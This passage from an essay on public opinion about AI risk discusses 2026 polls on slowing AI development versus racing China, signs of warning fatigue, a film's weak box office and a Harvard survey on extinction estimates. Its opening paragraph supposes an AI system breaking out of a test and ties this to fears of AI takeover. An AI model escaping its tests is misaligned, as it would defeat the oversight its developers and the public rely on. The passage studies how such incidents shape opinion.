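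Real events may also persuade people in a way that films can't. When an AI system breaks out of a test, people learn something about how likely the danger is, which is what sceptics of AI takeover mostly doubt. *The Day After* didn't show its viewers how likely nuclear war was. People may then judge other AIs by what one did. *The AI Double Standard: Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One* (2024) describes two preregistered experiments with stories about an office assistant. If people judge AIs this way outside the office, one company's accident would damage trust in its competitors too. But an incident can reassure people as well, since somebody noticed the attack and the company stopped it.

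Americans in the autumn of 2026 wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by Scripps News, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% preferred staying ahead.

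People who want both to slow AI development and to beat China may want everyone to slow down together. If so, their support depends on trusting a rival, as support for the nuclear freeze did, and opponents could attack it in the same way.

### Signs of fatigue

Concern was still rising or holding steady in these surveys, whereas we would expect it to fall if repeated warnings had worn the public out. Otto's figure roughly tripled in about three years, and Trippenbach and colleagues read several polls as showing that the share of people worried about losing control of AI stayed near 60%. They also found that public searches for "AI extinction" remained very low despite three years of publicity, but this isn't a sign of fatigue because interest was low from the start.

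In the trade press, TheWrap's *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'* argues that since the pandemic, audiences have avoided films about the troubles they are living through. Its example is *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about a reporter's investigation of Facebook, which took $5.5 million in its opening weekend, against $22 million for *The Social Network* in 2010. The film isn't about AI, and TheWrap also blames weaker direction and a change of lead actor. People may tire of paying to see films about a subject while still worrying about it.

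The Harvard survey comes closest to testing the effect of repeated warnings. After Soares's talk, people who had already heard a great deal about AI extinction changed their estimates much less than newcomers did, although both groups had started with similar estimates. This could be fatigue, but it would also be a reasonable response from people who had already considered the argument and heard little new in the talk.
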